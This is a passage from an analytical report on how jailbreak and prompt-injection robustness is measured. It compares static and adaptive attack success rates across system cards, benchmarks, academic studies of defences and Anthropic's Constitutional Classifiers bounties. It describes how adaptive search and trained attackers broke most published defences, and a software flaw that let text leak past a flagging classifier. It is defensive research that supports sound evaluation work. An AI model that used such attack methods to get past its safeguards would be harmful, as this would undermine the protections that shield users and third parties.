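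The same calculation suggests that Opus 5's result depends on very few successes. If Anthropic ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, a 0.2% success rate means about two succeeded. Two successes in different scenarios would give an average of 2.7% at 15 attempts, and two in the same scenario would give 2.2%, both close to the reported 2.0%. Opus 4.8's rate of 0.5% would be about six successes. That difference could be chance, so the benchmark alone would be weak evidence that Opus 5 is more robust. The larger differences in the coding, computer-use and browser tests are better evidence.

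Choosing attacks that transfer between models makes the pool stronger but narrower. An attack that worked on several models probably exploits a weakness they share, so it has a better chance against a new model than an attack picked at random. But this selection discards attacks that worked on only one model. If Opus 5 has a weakness that other models lack, the pool is unlikely to contain an attack that exploits it, whereas an adaptive attacker working on Opus 5 would look for one.

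Anthropic calls reliance on static benchmarks "a common pitfall" directly after reporting these results, and the warning also applies to the Gray Swan benchmark. A fixed pool of attacks is still useful for comparing models, because every model faces the same attacks and the people who wrote them were trying hard to succeed.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat comparing attack success rates as a measurement problem. Each rate estimates an underlying quantity, such as the chance that a given kind of attacker gets a given kind of forbidden result from a given system. Two rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and both estimate it reasonably well. A rate that counts attempts and one that counts scenarios estimate different quantities, however carefully the testers worked. Rates that estimate the same quantity still can't be compared if,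 for instance, an automated judge misreads one model's replies more often than the other's.

Anthropic's comparison between Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol meets most of the first condition. Both models faced the same pool with the same number of attempts, and within 15 attempts the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against Sol. However, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include some. This difference does not undermine the conclusion because its direction is known. Any hidden safeguards would have helped Sol, which still did worse.

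Sol is more vulnerable, but the size of the gap is less certain. After one attempt, the success rate is 3.1% against Sol and 0.2% against the other model, so Sol is about 15 times as vulnerable. After 15 attempts it is 10 times as vulnerable, and the ratio could shrink further with more attempts. A claim that one model is ten times safer than another is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts.

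Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because participants attacked that model in the competition. The attacks they developed against it had already succeeded on it, but they have to transfer to succeed on a model that was not in the competition. This pool of attacks therefore makes Gemini 3.1 Pro look worse than an equally robust model that participants did not attack.

The coding test may have the same problem. Shade refined its attacks on "a previous set of models", which Anthropic does not name. If Opus 4.8 was among them, the attacks were fitted to it, and their 7.03% success rate per attempt against it is not comparable with the 0.56% against Opus 5. The rates below 0.5% for the newer Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 fit this explanation, but they fit a real improvement in all three newer models equally well. The computer-use results suggest a real improvement, at least for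 Opus 5, because Shade optimised its attacks directly against those test cases and Opus 5 still did far better than Opus 4.8.

A model can be called "the most robust" only for a named surface and setting, because a comparison that is valid on one surface may not hold on another. At release, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. In the later browser test without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts and 71 of 129 scenarios. Sonnet 5 did best in that test, at 0.93% of attempts with extended thinking, but it was less robust than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in computer use. Extended thinking has no consistent effect either. With it on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less often in coding (7.03% against 17.44%) and more often in the browser (31.5% against 17.8%).

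Refusal rates and resistance rates are not directly comparable, even when both come from coding tests. Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests from users ten times each, and Opus 5 refused 89% of the time. It also resisted 99.4% of injection attempts, in which the user is the victim. The two sets of tests may not be equally difficult, so these figures do not show that the model is better at resisting injections than at refusing harmful requests.

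One remedy is to change a single condition at a time, such as the model, while keeping the scenarios, attacker, number of attempts and judge the same. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) applies a method described in the title as "adaptive, isolated-variable" to 14 models. Adapting the attacks conflicts with holding them constant, because an adaptive attacker will send different attacks to different models. A tester can instead hold the attacker's starting point, knowledge and budget constant. The attack success rate then measures how often the same effort succeeds against each model, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

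### What a robustness score hides

Some developers report the share of attacks that fail and call it robustness. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions that should take priority over their own.

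Scores of 99.99% and 97.13% correspond to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect injections succeeded nearly 300 times as often. The exact ratio is uncertain because 99.99% is rounded. Failure rates make differences between high scores easier to see.

A score of 97.13% would also mean different things after one attempt and after 15. On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, would have a robustness of 96.9% after one attempt but 80.0% after 15, using the same scenarios and the same pool of attacks.

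Averaging hides where the failures are. In computer use, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 7.5% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 13. The average is 0.54%, which would become a robustness score of 99.46% and suggest a small risk everywhere. An average also gives every scenario the same weight, so leaking a calendar entry counts as much as emptying a bank account. A developer could weight scenarios by harm, but it would have to publish the weights, because different weights could reverse the ranking of two models.

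A single score can also hide a failed layer of defence. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a clear example. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model before release, including one with the external biology classifiers switched off. On a set of requests for help evading screening, an early version without the classifiers rarely refused, while every version with full production safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The finished product would have had a perfect score on this test both before and after the repair, even though before the repair a jailbreak that got past the classifiers would have met little further resistance.

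### Differences between developers

The question of which layer a rate describes also applies to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. A jailbreak rate measured on Mythos would be a poor guide to Fable's, because the two differ in their safeguards. A prompt injection rate might carry over better if both products use the same probes.

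The table of contents in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows that the system card for the two models keeps Anthropic's usual structure. Prompt injection is in section 5.2, as it was for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. This makes the results easy to find, but the changes between those two earlier cards are a reason to check the attacker and the scenarios before comparing numbers.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra put static jailbreak tests, multi-turn jailbreak tests and prompt injection under separate headings. The "static" label is helpful because readers know not to expect an adaptive attacker. "Multi-turn" is less clear. The attacker sends several messages in one conversation, but those messages could come from a script prepared in advance or from someone who reads each reply. OpenAI's October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna kept the multi-turn and prompt injection headings but had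 none for static jailbreaks. If OpenAI has stopped running the static test, it has given up an easy comparison with older models to concentrate on a harder test.

For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses jailbreak robustness as part of the card's chapter on safeguards against severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has sections on threat modelling, including one for biological and chemical misuse. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. It is the right starting point for a jailbreak rate because readers can compare the tested attacker with it. If the threat model includes a patient expert with many accounts, for example, a rate for single attempts by an automated attacker covers only a small part of it.

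The attacker's identity also matters because whoever runs a test chooses the attacks. PromptArmor, a security company, runs its own benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes it as "the only known benchmark" with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is correct, a reader who had seen only the other benchmarks might have taken their zero success rates as evidence that Carbon was secure. PromptArmor generates its attacks from methods its researchers have found in real use, and it checks success with fixed rules instead of using a model to judge the results. It also has a commercial interest in finding vulnerabilities, while a developer has an interest in not finding them. Both could publish accurate rates and still leave opposite impressions.

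A system card for an open-weight model should report the jailbreak rate without removable safeguards, from tests that give the attacker white-box access. The developer may run classifiers on its own website, but someone who wants a jailbreak can download the model, run it without them, retrain it to remove its refusals, and use its parameters to design attacks. For prompt injection, the card should report rates both with and without safeguards that others can copy. The person running the agent wants to be protected, and a company that downloads the model can install its own probes. The rate with safeguards on is informative if the company can install the same ones.

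### Reasons for publishing less

When Anthropic asked a Claude model to review part of the Opus 5 card for omissions, Anthropic listed three kinds of information it did not want to publish: competitively sensitive details, details that would draw undue attention to ways of misusing Opus 5, and claims it could not substantiate. The review concerned the chapter on the model's own behaviour, but developers could have the same reasons to leave out attack rates.

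The most serious concern is that disclosure could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the text of a successful attack, particularly one from the Gray Swan pool, which the organisers selected because its attacks work on several models. Attacks from the pool broke GPT-5.6 Luna within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, so publishing them would give attackers a working tool. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts, the number of scenarios, the safeguard setting or how the tester decided that an attack had worked, because these details don't show how to write an attack.

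Whether to publish the rate itself is a harder question. Knowing that one model is ten times as vulnerable as another could help an attacker choose a target, but an attacker can often find this out with little effort by trying both, and does not need a precise estimate. The rate is more useful to a hospital or bank choosing an agent, which would need staff, scenarios and a collection of attacks to measure the rate itself. Publishing a weakness before the developer can fix it would be a mistake, but that only justifies a delay.

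Competitive sensitivity is a weaker reason, since Anthropic has published several unflattering results, including a 78.6% attack success rate for Opus 4.6 in computer use and 38 of 40 coding scenarios broken for Opus 4.8 without extended thinking. It released both models anyway. Still, a customer who sees 78.6% on one company's card and a robustness score of 97.13% on another's may well choose the second company, even though the first figure is the share of goals a strong attacker achieved after 200 attempts and the second may measure something much easier. Publishing the harder test therefore puts a company at a disadvantage. That disadvantage would shrink if all developers reported the same units and attempt counts, so this objection is partly an argument for common reporting rules.

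Developers who want to avoid publishing unsupported claims have a reason to add information. Anthropic does this well in one place. With probes enabled, the attack success rate in computer use for Opus 5 without extended thinking rose from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic explains that the difference is one additional success in 2,800 attempts and indistinguishable from noise. Without that explanation, readers could have concluded that the probes made the model less safe.

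Developers and testers also keep some tests secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them, but this makes a bad result harder to explain. In the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with extended thinking and 14.8% without it, the reverse of the pattern in earlier Claude models. Anthropic could not examine the cause because Gray Swan had withheld the scenarios and the model's responses. The result did not recur in Anthropic's other tests, so it may be specific to the benchmark's 19 scenarios.

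Giving outside testers more access than the public gets can address several of these concerns at once. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, including an unreleased version with no biological safeguards. It sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions on November 6. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its account on December 2. By the time readers learned that the model's own refusals had failed, attackers could no longer use the version that had failed.

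## Controlled experiments: the same defence under static and adaptive attack

Developers often change the model, the attacker and the scenarios between system cards, so readers can't tell from the reported rates how much of a difference is due to the attacker alone. Researchers can measure the attacker's effect by running a static attack set and an adaptive attacker against the same defence on the same model.

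An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences against such images and found that seven worked mainly by hiding the information that standard attack programs use to choose their alterations. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose inventors had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, which shows that an inventor's own adaptive test can be too weak. Nasr and colleagues write that the only training that gave classifiers meaningful robustness was training that attacks the classifier throughout. It protects only against the kinds of alteration that the attack can make.

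### Twelve defences, retested

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in a study published in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates when their inventors tested them. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The defences work in four ways. Three add text to the prompt, for instance to mark which parts are data or to repeat the user's request at the end. Three retrain the model on examples of attacks. Four put a safeguard classifier around the model. The remaining two run a hidden check, such as asking a model to repeat a secret word while it reads the suspicious text, and treat a failure as a sign of attack.

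Against eight of the defences, the attacker was a search program built around a language model. It generated attacks and revised the most promising ones using the defended agent's behaviour and a score from another model, with up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defence was a classifier, the program also received the classifier's confidence. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks such as handling messages or booking travel. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

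For the other four defences, the researchers trained an attacking model by rewarding its better attempts, in 32 sessions of five attempts per target. They gave this attacker a description of the defence and based its reward partly on the probabilities the defended model assigned to particular outputs. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds text to the prompt, and every time against two of the retrained models, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

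The table shows the search program's results for two of the four models it attacked. The static test used a single fixed template from AgentDojo.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search ASR | GPT-5 Mini, static ASR | GPT-5 Mini, search ASR | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
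| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI classifier | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor classifier | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The static test could not have detected an improvement from any defence on GPT-5 Mini, because attack success was 0% in every row, including the one with no defence. The search program succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time.

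GPT-5 Mini and PIGuard were partial exceptions to the general collapse. GPT-5 Mini resisted better than the other models. The researchers believe a larger budget would break it too, but they did not test this. The attack success rate against PIGuard never rose above 71% on any model, but installing it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, a loss few companies would accept.

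### How far static rates understate the risk

Nasr and colleagues set out to break defences, and they warn that their success rates may not be comparable across defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more uniform comparison of seven existing defences on the small model Qwen3-4B. For each defence, it records the success rates of the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack. These rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between the two averages was 11.5 percentage points.

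Adaptation may not explain the whole rise. The static rates cover 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so the researchers ran them on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. Taking the highest of six rates, each measured on 40 cases, can also favour an attack that succeeded partly by luck. On the undefended Qwen model, the six adaptive attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on average, slightly less than the 33.3% average for the static ones. Adaptive attacks are therefore not always stronger than static ones, but a real attacker would be free to choose the best adaptive attack.

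*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a comparison of four versions of Qwen3.6-27B. One was undefended, and the other three were trained to ignore instructions hidden in text, each with a different method. The methods were Meta-SecAlign, which already existed, GRPO, which scores whole answers, and the paper's own method, SecOPD. All the rates below are shares of test examples on which the model followed the hidden instruction.

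| Version of the model | Any of six fixed attacks | Weak adaptive test | Trained attacker, ten tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The weak adaptive test takes one kind of fixed attack and adjusts it to the model's input format. It is adaptive because its design uses knowledge of the target, but nobody revises it when it fails. Its success rates are lower than the static test's because the static test counts an example as broken if any of six attacks works. For the last column, the researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defence and gave it ten tries at each of 1,024 new examples. Someone who saw only the 5.5% would have thought Meta-SecAlign nearly solved the problem, and the label "adaptive" would have made that mistake more likely.

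Even a high success rate for an adaptive attack applies only to the combination of attacker, model and task tested. Nasr and colleagues' search program broke a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model in 96% of scenarios, close to the 94.0% here. In He and colleagues' tests, six adaptive attacks on a much smaller Meta-SecAlign model succeeded only 12.5% of the time on average.

### Whether static tests rank defences correctly

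A static test that understates every rate could still help a buyer if it ranked the defences correctly, which sometimes happens. In the table above, the four models rank in the same order on all three tests.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense* reports a mixed result. The researchers ran 300 harmful requests against two small open models, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with an attacker who had up to ten attempts. They compared a self-reminder (an instruction to stay safe), spotlighting (markers that label the user's text as data) and their own layered defence. The layered defence uses both, then has the model reread its answer in a fresh context and withhold it if it looks harmful.

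| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, static | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, static | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, the defences kept the same ranking under adaptive attack but lost most of their protection. The layered defence removed 71% of successful attacks in the static test, but only 39% when the attacker had ten attempts. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting were indistinguishable in the static test, but the adaptive attacker broke spotlighting about twice as often. The layered defence did much better on Llama than on Qwen, still removing about three quarters of successful attacks. It depends on the model recognising its own harmful answers, so its rate on one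 model is a poor guide to its rate on another.

The layered defence also raised the false refusal rate on harmless questions written to look harmful, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. To limit false refusals, an earlier version applied the extra protection only to requests that a classifier flagged. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

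In the study by He and colleagues, static ranking fails most clearly for PIGuard. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard has the lowest average static rate of the seven existing defences (3.33%) but the highest average adaptive rate (33.8%). The same happens on Llama. On Qwen, the correlation between the defences' rankings by average static rate and by average adaptive rate is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Without PIGuard, the correlation is about 0.8, so static tests ranked the other six defences fairly well.

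Nasr and colleagues found nearly the opposite for PIGuard. On three of their four models, it had the lowest or joint lowest attack success rate under static attack and the lowest under adaptive attack. The results may conflict because the two teams' setups differed in how strictly they blocked text. In one study, PIGuard stopped Gemini from completing nearly half its ordinary tasks, while in the other, Qwen3-4B completed about as many with PIGuard as without it. A classifier that blocks more text is harder to get past, so comparing attack success rates without also comparing how many ordinary tasks are completed can reverse a ranking.

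### Repetition against feedback

*A Layered Input-Output Defense* separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of seeing Qwen's replies, using a random sample of 100 requests. In one run the attacker saw the replies, and in the other it learned only that each attempt had failed.

| Attacker | Undefended model, requests broken | Layered defence, requests broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
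| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

Most of the rise came from repetition. Against the layered defence, ten attempts made without seeing the replies succeeded on 30 more requests than the static test, and seeing the replies added only seven. That difference of seven is not statistically significant, but 100 requests are too few to rule out a substantial benefit from feedback, and the reported significance level is compatible with an advantage of nearly 20 requests. When the researchers repeated the full attack with a different random seed, the totals were the same but about a quarter of the requests changed outcome.

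The hidden-reply attacker still had some information, namely that its earlier attempts had failed, so it could avoid repeating them. The attacker in both runs was a small model with seven billion parameters, which may have been poor at working out why an attempt failed.

The researchers conclude that making refusals less informative is unlikely to help much. That is reasonable for this attacker, but other experiments suggest that learning matters more against some defences. Nasr and colleagues' attacker did badly at first against Data Sentinel, one of the two hidden checks, but improved sharply once it found a few attempts that partly worked. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% when it knew the design. A defence that relies on a secret procedure gives the attacker more to learn than a general reminder to be safe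 does.

An adaptive attack also tends to be specific to its target. In the layered-defence study, attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen were each replayed once against Llama with the same defence, and only 7% succeeded. A static test set built from those attacks would have made Llama look far safer than it was, even though every attack in it had recently beaten the same defence on Qwen.

### Three Claude models and five judges

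Most of these experiments used small or older models, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An earlier section cited this study by its subtitle for counting every attempt. The attacker saw only the models' text, and a language model wrote the adaptive attacks without human help.

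| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six fixed templates, share of attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One rewriting of each request, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search, share of requests | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The tree search tries several versions of each request, keeps the ones that come closest and develops them, for up to three rounds. Against Opus 4.8, it succeeded on at least eight times the share of requests that the templates did. The templates had 80 successes, which amount to at most 1.0% of requests even if each was on a different request. The two success rates differ by a factor of 50, but they are not directly comparable because the template rate counts each of six tries per request separately, while the search rate counts each request once. Against Fable 5, the templates succeeded on at most 0.2% of requests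 and the search on 5.0%.

Much of this gap may have little to do with feedback. Against Fable 5.1, a single rewriting made without seeing any reply did almost as well as the tree search. Of the 477 initial successes against Fable 5 that Franco plots by round, 247 came in the first round of the search. The attacking model writes new text for each request. The templates are old and well known, so developers have had time to train against them. A static set can therefore fail because its attacks are out of date, even before anyone adapts to the defence.

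Franco took unusual care over scoring. During each attack, an automated scorer flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed each flagged reply, and it counted as a jailbreak only if at least four judged it harmful. Over 6,840 flagged attempts, the judges disagreed widely:

- GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5%
- Qwen3.8 Max confirmed 66.0%
- Grok 4.6 confirmed 59.2%
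- DeepSeek V4 Pro confirmed 58.3%
- Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%

A tester who judged the replies with only GPT-6 Astra Pro would have reported more than three times as many jailbreaks as one who judged the same replies with only Gemini. The four more lenient judges agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, but with Gemini on 53% to 59%.

The number of votes required can even change the ranking. The next table combines the results of the tree search and the single rewriting, the two attacks used on all three models.

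| Model | One vote needed | Three votes needed | Four votes needed (the study's rule) | All five votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 does worst depends on the rule. The panel can't recover successes that the first scorer missed, so all these rates are probably too low. No human has checked the judgments on a large scale. Franco read a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the confirmed replies began like refusals before supplying the harmful content, so a judge that read only the opening lines would have got them wrong.

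The comparison with Fable 5.1 has another weakness. Franco tested it some months after the other two models, with a newer attacking model because the first was no longer the strongest available, and with a different scorer guiding the tree search. Some of Fable 5.1's higher rate could come from a better attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both attacks about equally, whereas the gap between the Fable models is far larger for the single rewriting. This argument is unconvincing because the single rewriting depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. Fable 5.1's improvement on requests related to child safety is better evidence, since a stronger attacker should have made it look worse there. Franco accepts that only the direction of the difference is defensible, and that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

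Fable 5 also gave no answer to 43.9% of attempts in the two shared attacks, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the tree search succeeded about equally often against both models, 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco therefore attributes much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search to its refusal rate. An empty reply protects against attack as well as any other refusal, but the study used only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether Fable 5 leaves harmless questions unanswered as often.

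### Are the attackers realistic?

Some laboratory attackers have access and budgets that real ones lack. An ordinary customer of a hosted chatbot does not see the probabilities that Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker used, and Peng and colleagues' count of "ten tries" excludes the queries used to train the attacker beforehand. Nasr and colleagues say that they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, and did not study how hard it was.

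The objection is weaker for the search program. When it succeeded, it first did so after a median of 13 to 46 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the limit of 800 does little to explain the high rates. An attacker could also realistically see the confidence of the three open classifiers in the study, by downloading them and practising in private. This is less realistic for Model Armor, a proprietary Google product.

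An attacker can also do considerable damage with few resources. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, the attacker did not know which defence it faced and had only ten attempts. The researchers ran the attacking model and its target together on one consumer graphics card, and each request took about four minutes. The success rate against the layered defence on Qwen still rose from 9.7% to 45.0%. A company that publishes only a static rate therefore cannot easily claim that such a test is too expensive.

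### Trained defences that held up

Two of the newer defences did much better than those in the 2025 study. SecOPD trains a model on text that contains hidden instructions. While the model answers, a frozen copy of the original model gets the same task without the hidden instructions and scores each word of the answer by how likely the copy would have been to write it. Words that appear only because of the attack get low scores even when the rest of the answer is good, a distinction that a method scoring whole answers cannot make.

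RETA, a defence by He and colleagues, trains an agent to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's task. Another model generates the training attacks and is rewarded when they succeed and when they use strategies unlike its earlier ones. On both models tested, each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. The highest success rate on Qwen3-4B was 7.5%, or three of 40 cases. Even if the 40 cases were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 18%.

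The teams disagree about why earlier training failed. He et al. blame the narrow range of training examples. When they trained a model only on static attacks, an adaptive search still succeeded in 50.0% of cases, compared with 7.5% against their full method. Peng et al. blame training that scores whole answers. They trained SecOPD on the same simple kinds of attack as Meta-SecAlign but changed how the model learned from them, which cut the trained attacker's success rate from 94.0% to 9.0%. Both teams could be right, since their models and attacks differ, but the second result shows that a model can sometimes learn to resist attacks much stronger than those it trained on.

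Both defences have gaps. Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD with the trained attacker only on text tasks. For agents that use tools, they report a 4.7% success rate for static attacks, an average that includes 0.5% in AgentDojo's workspace scenarios and 24.8% in its Slack scenarios. RETA sometimes recognises an instruction as untrusted and then carries it out anyway, because its training rewards the final outcome and not whether each action matches the reasoning before it.

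In both cases, the inventors of the defence also chose the adaptive attacks. They used strong published ones, which is better than most earlier work, but the history of image classifiers is a reason to wait for outsiders to try to break the defences. Data Sentinel is another reason. Its inventors reported that it missed almost no attacks, including adaptive ones, but Nasr and colleagues later got past it. Peng and colleagues accept that future attacks may break their model.

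### Designs that deny untrusted text any authority

Another approach is to limit what an attack can achieve instead of trying to make the model recognise it. For example, an agent may plan all its actions before it reads any outside material, so a hidden instruction can't add a step. Nasr et al. left such designs out of their tests because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. He et al. left them out for a similar reason, so the high attack success rates in these studies do not apply to every possible defence.

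*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a design of this kind. Ordinary code labels each piece of text by its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything derived from several sources gets the lowest of their labels. A separate program, which contains no language model, chooses the task from the highest-ranked instruction and allows an outside action only if the inputs controlling that action rank high enough. A web page's claims about its own authority have no effect because the program doesn't use them.

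There are finitely many labels, so Shkolnikov could check every combination up to a certain size. None of the 8,729 combinations let a low-ranked source change the task or authorise an action, and a short mathematical argument extends the result to any number of inputs. Unlike a measured rate, this guarantee does not weaken when an attacker tries again, learns the design or uses a better model. It assumes that the labels are correct and nobody has tampered with the program that enforces them.

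The guarantee covers the model's actions but not its answers, which a hidden instruction can still change. Shkolnikov therefore also has the model strip commands from low-ranked text before using it. This step has only a measured success rate, not a guarantee. It stopped 94% of static attacks and 87% of adaptive ones, in which another language model had ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios. With so few scenarios, the 95% interval for the adaptive result is 70% to 95%, so the apparent decline could be due to chance.

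Such designs also restrict what an agent can do. Nasr and colleagues note that planning in advance suits only some tasks and noticeably reduces usefulness. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the agent must either take direction from the email or ask the user to approve each step. Even when the task is fixed in advance, its details may have to come from untrusted text. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the design can prevent the invoice from starting a second payment, but if the agent takes the account number from the invoice, a forged invoice can still make it pay the wrong person.

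## Bug bounties and competitions: what human attackers find

When researchers test a defence in the laboratory, they choose the attacker and how many tries it gets. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to break a live defence. The participants see how the system responds and can change their approach as often as they like, so they are adaptive attackers. A competition works similarly, but the participants compete for a pool of prizes.

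The result of a bug bounty or competition is usually a count of breaks, hours or prizes rather than a rate on a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic has published both kinds of result for its Constitutional Classifiers, so we can check whether the rate predicted what human attackers would find.

### One defence measured three ways

Constitutional Classifiers are safeguards that screen both the user's request and the model's answer. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The table combines results from that paper and from Anthropic's summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

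| Test | Attackers | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic attacks | 10,000 automatically generated prompts | One prompt gets a harmful answer | 4.4% of prompts succeeded, against 86% without the classifiers |
| First bounty | 183 active participants, about 4,720 hours over two months | One jailbreak gets answers to all ten questions | No winner |
| Public demonstration | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours in a week | One jailbreak gets answers to all eight questions | Four participants answered all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

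For the first bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants, told them how the system worked and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the system to answer. A language model compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, but nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five.

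One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let participants receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic therefore did not count the report against the classifiers, although a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

The public demonstration ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total. Anthropic reports 339 participants, and its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the participant count probably excludes anyone who failed that level.

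Two conditions made the demonstration easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In production it could have updated them, or investigated users who kept triggering them.

The first bounty also tested a stricter system than the one to which the 4.4% applies. Its prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept in a product. The later version, used in the synthetic test, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

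### Whether the synthetic rate foretold the human result

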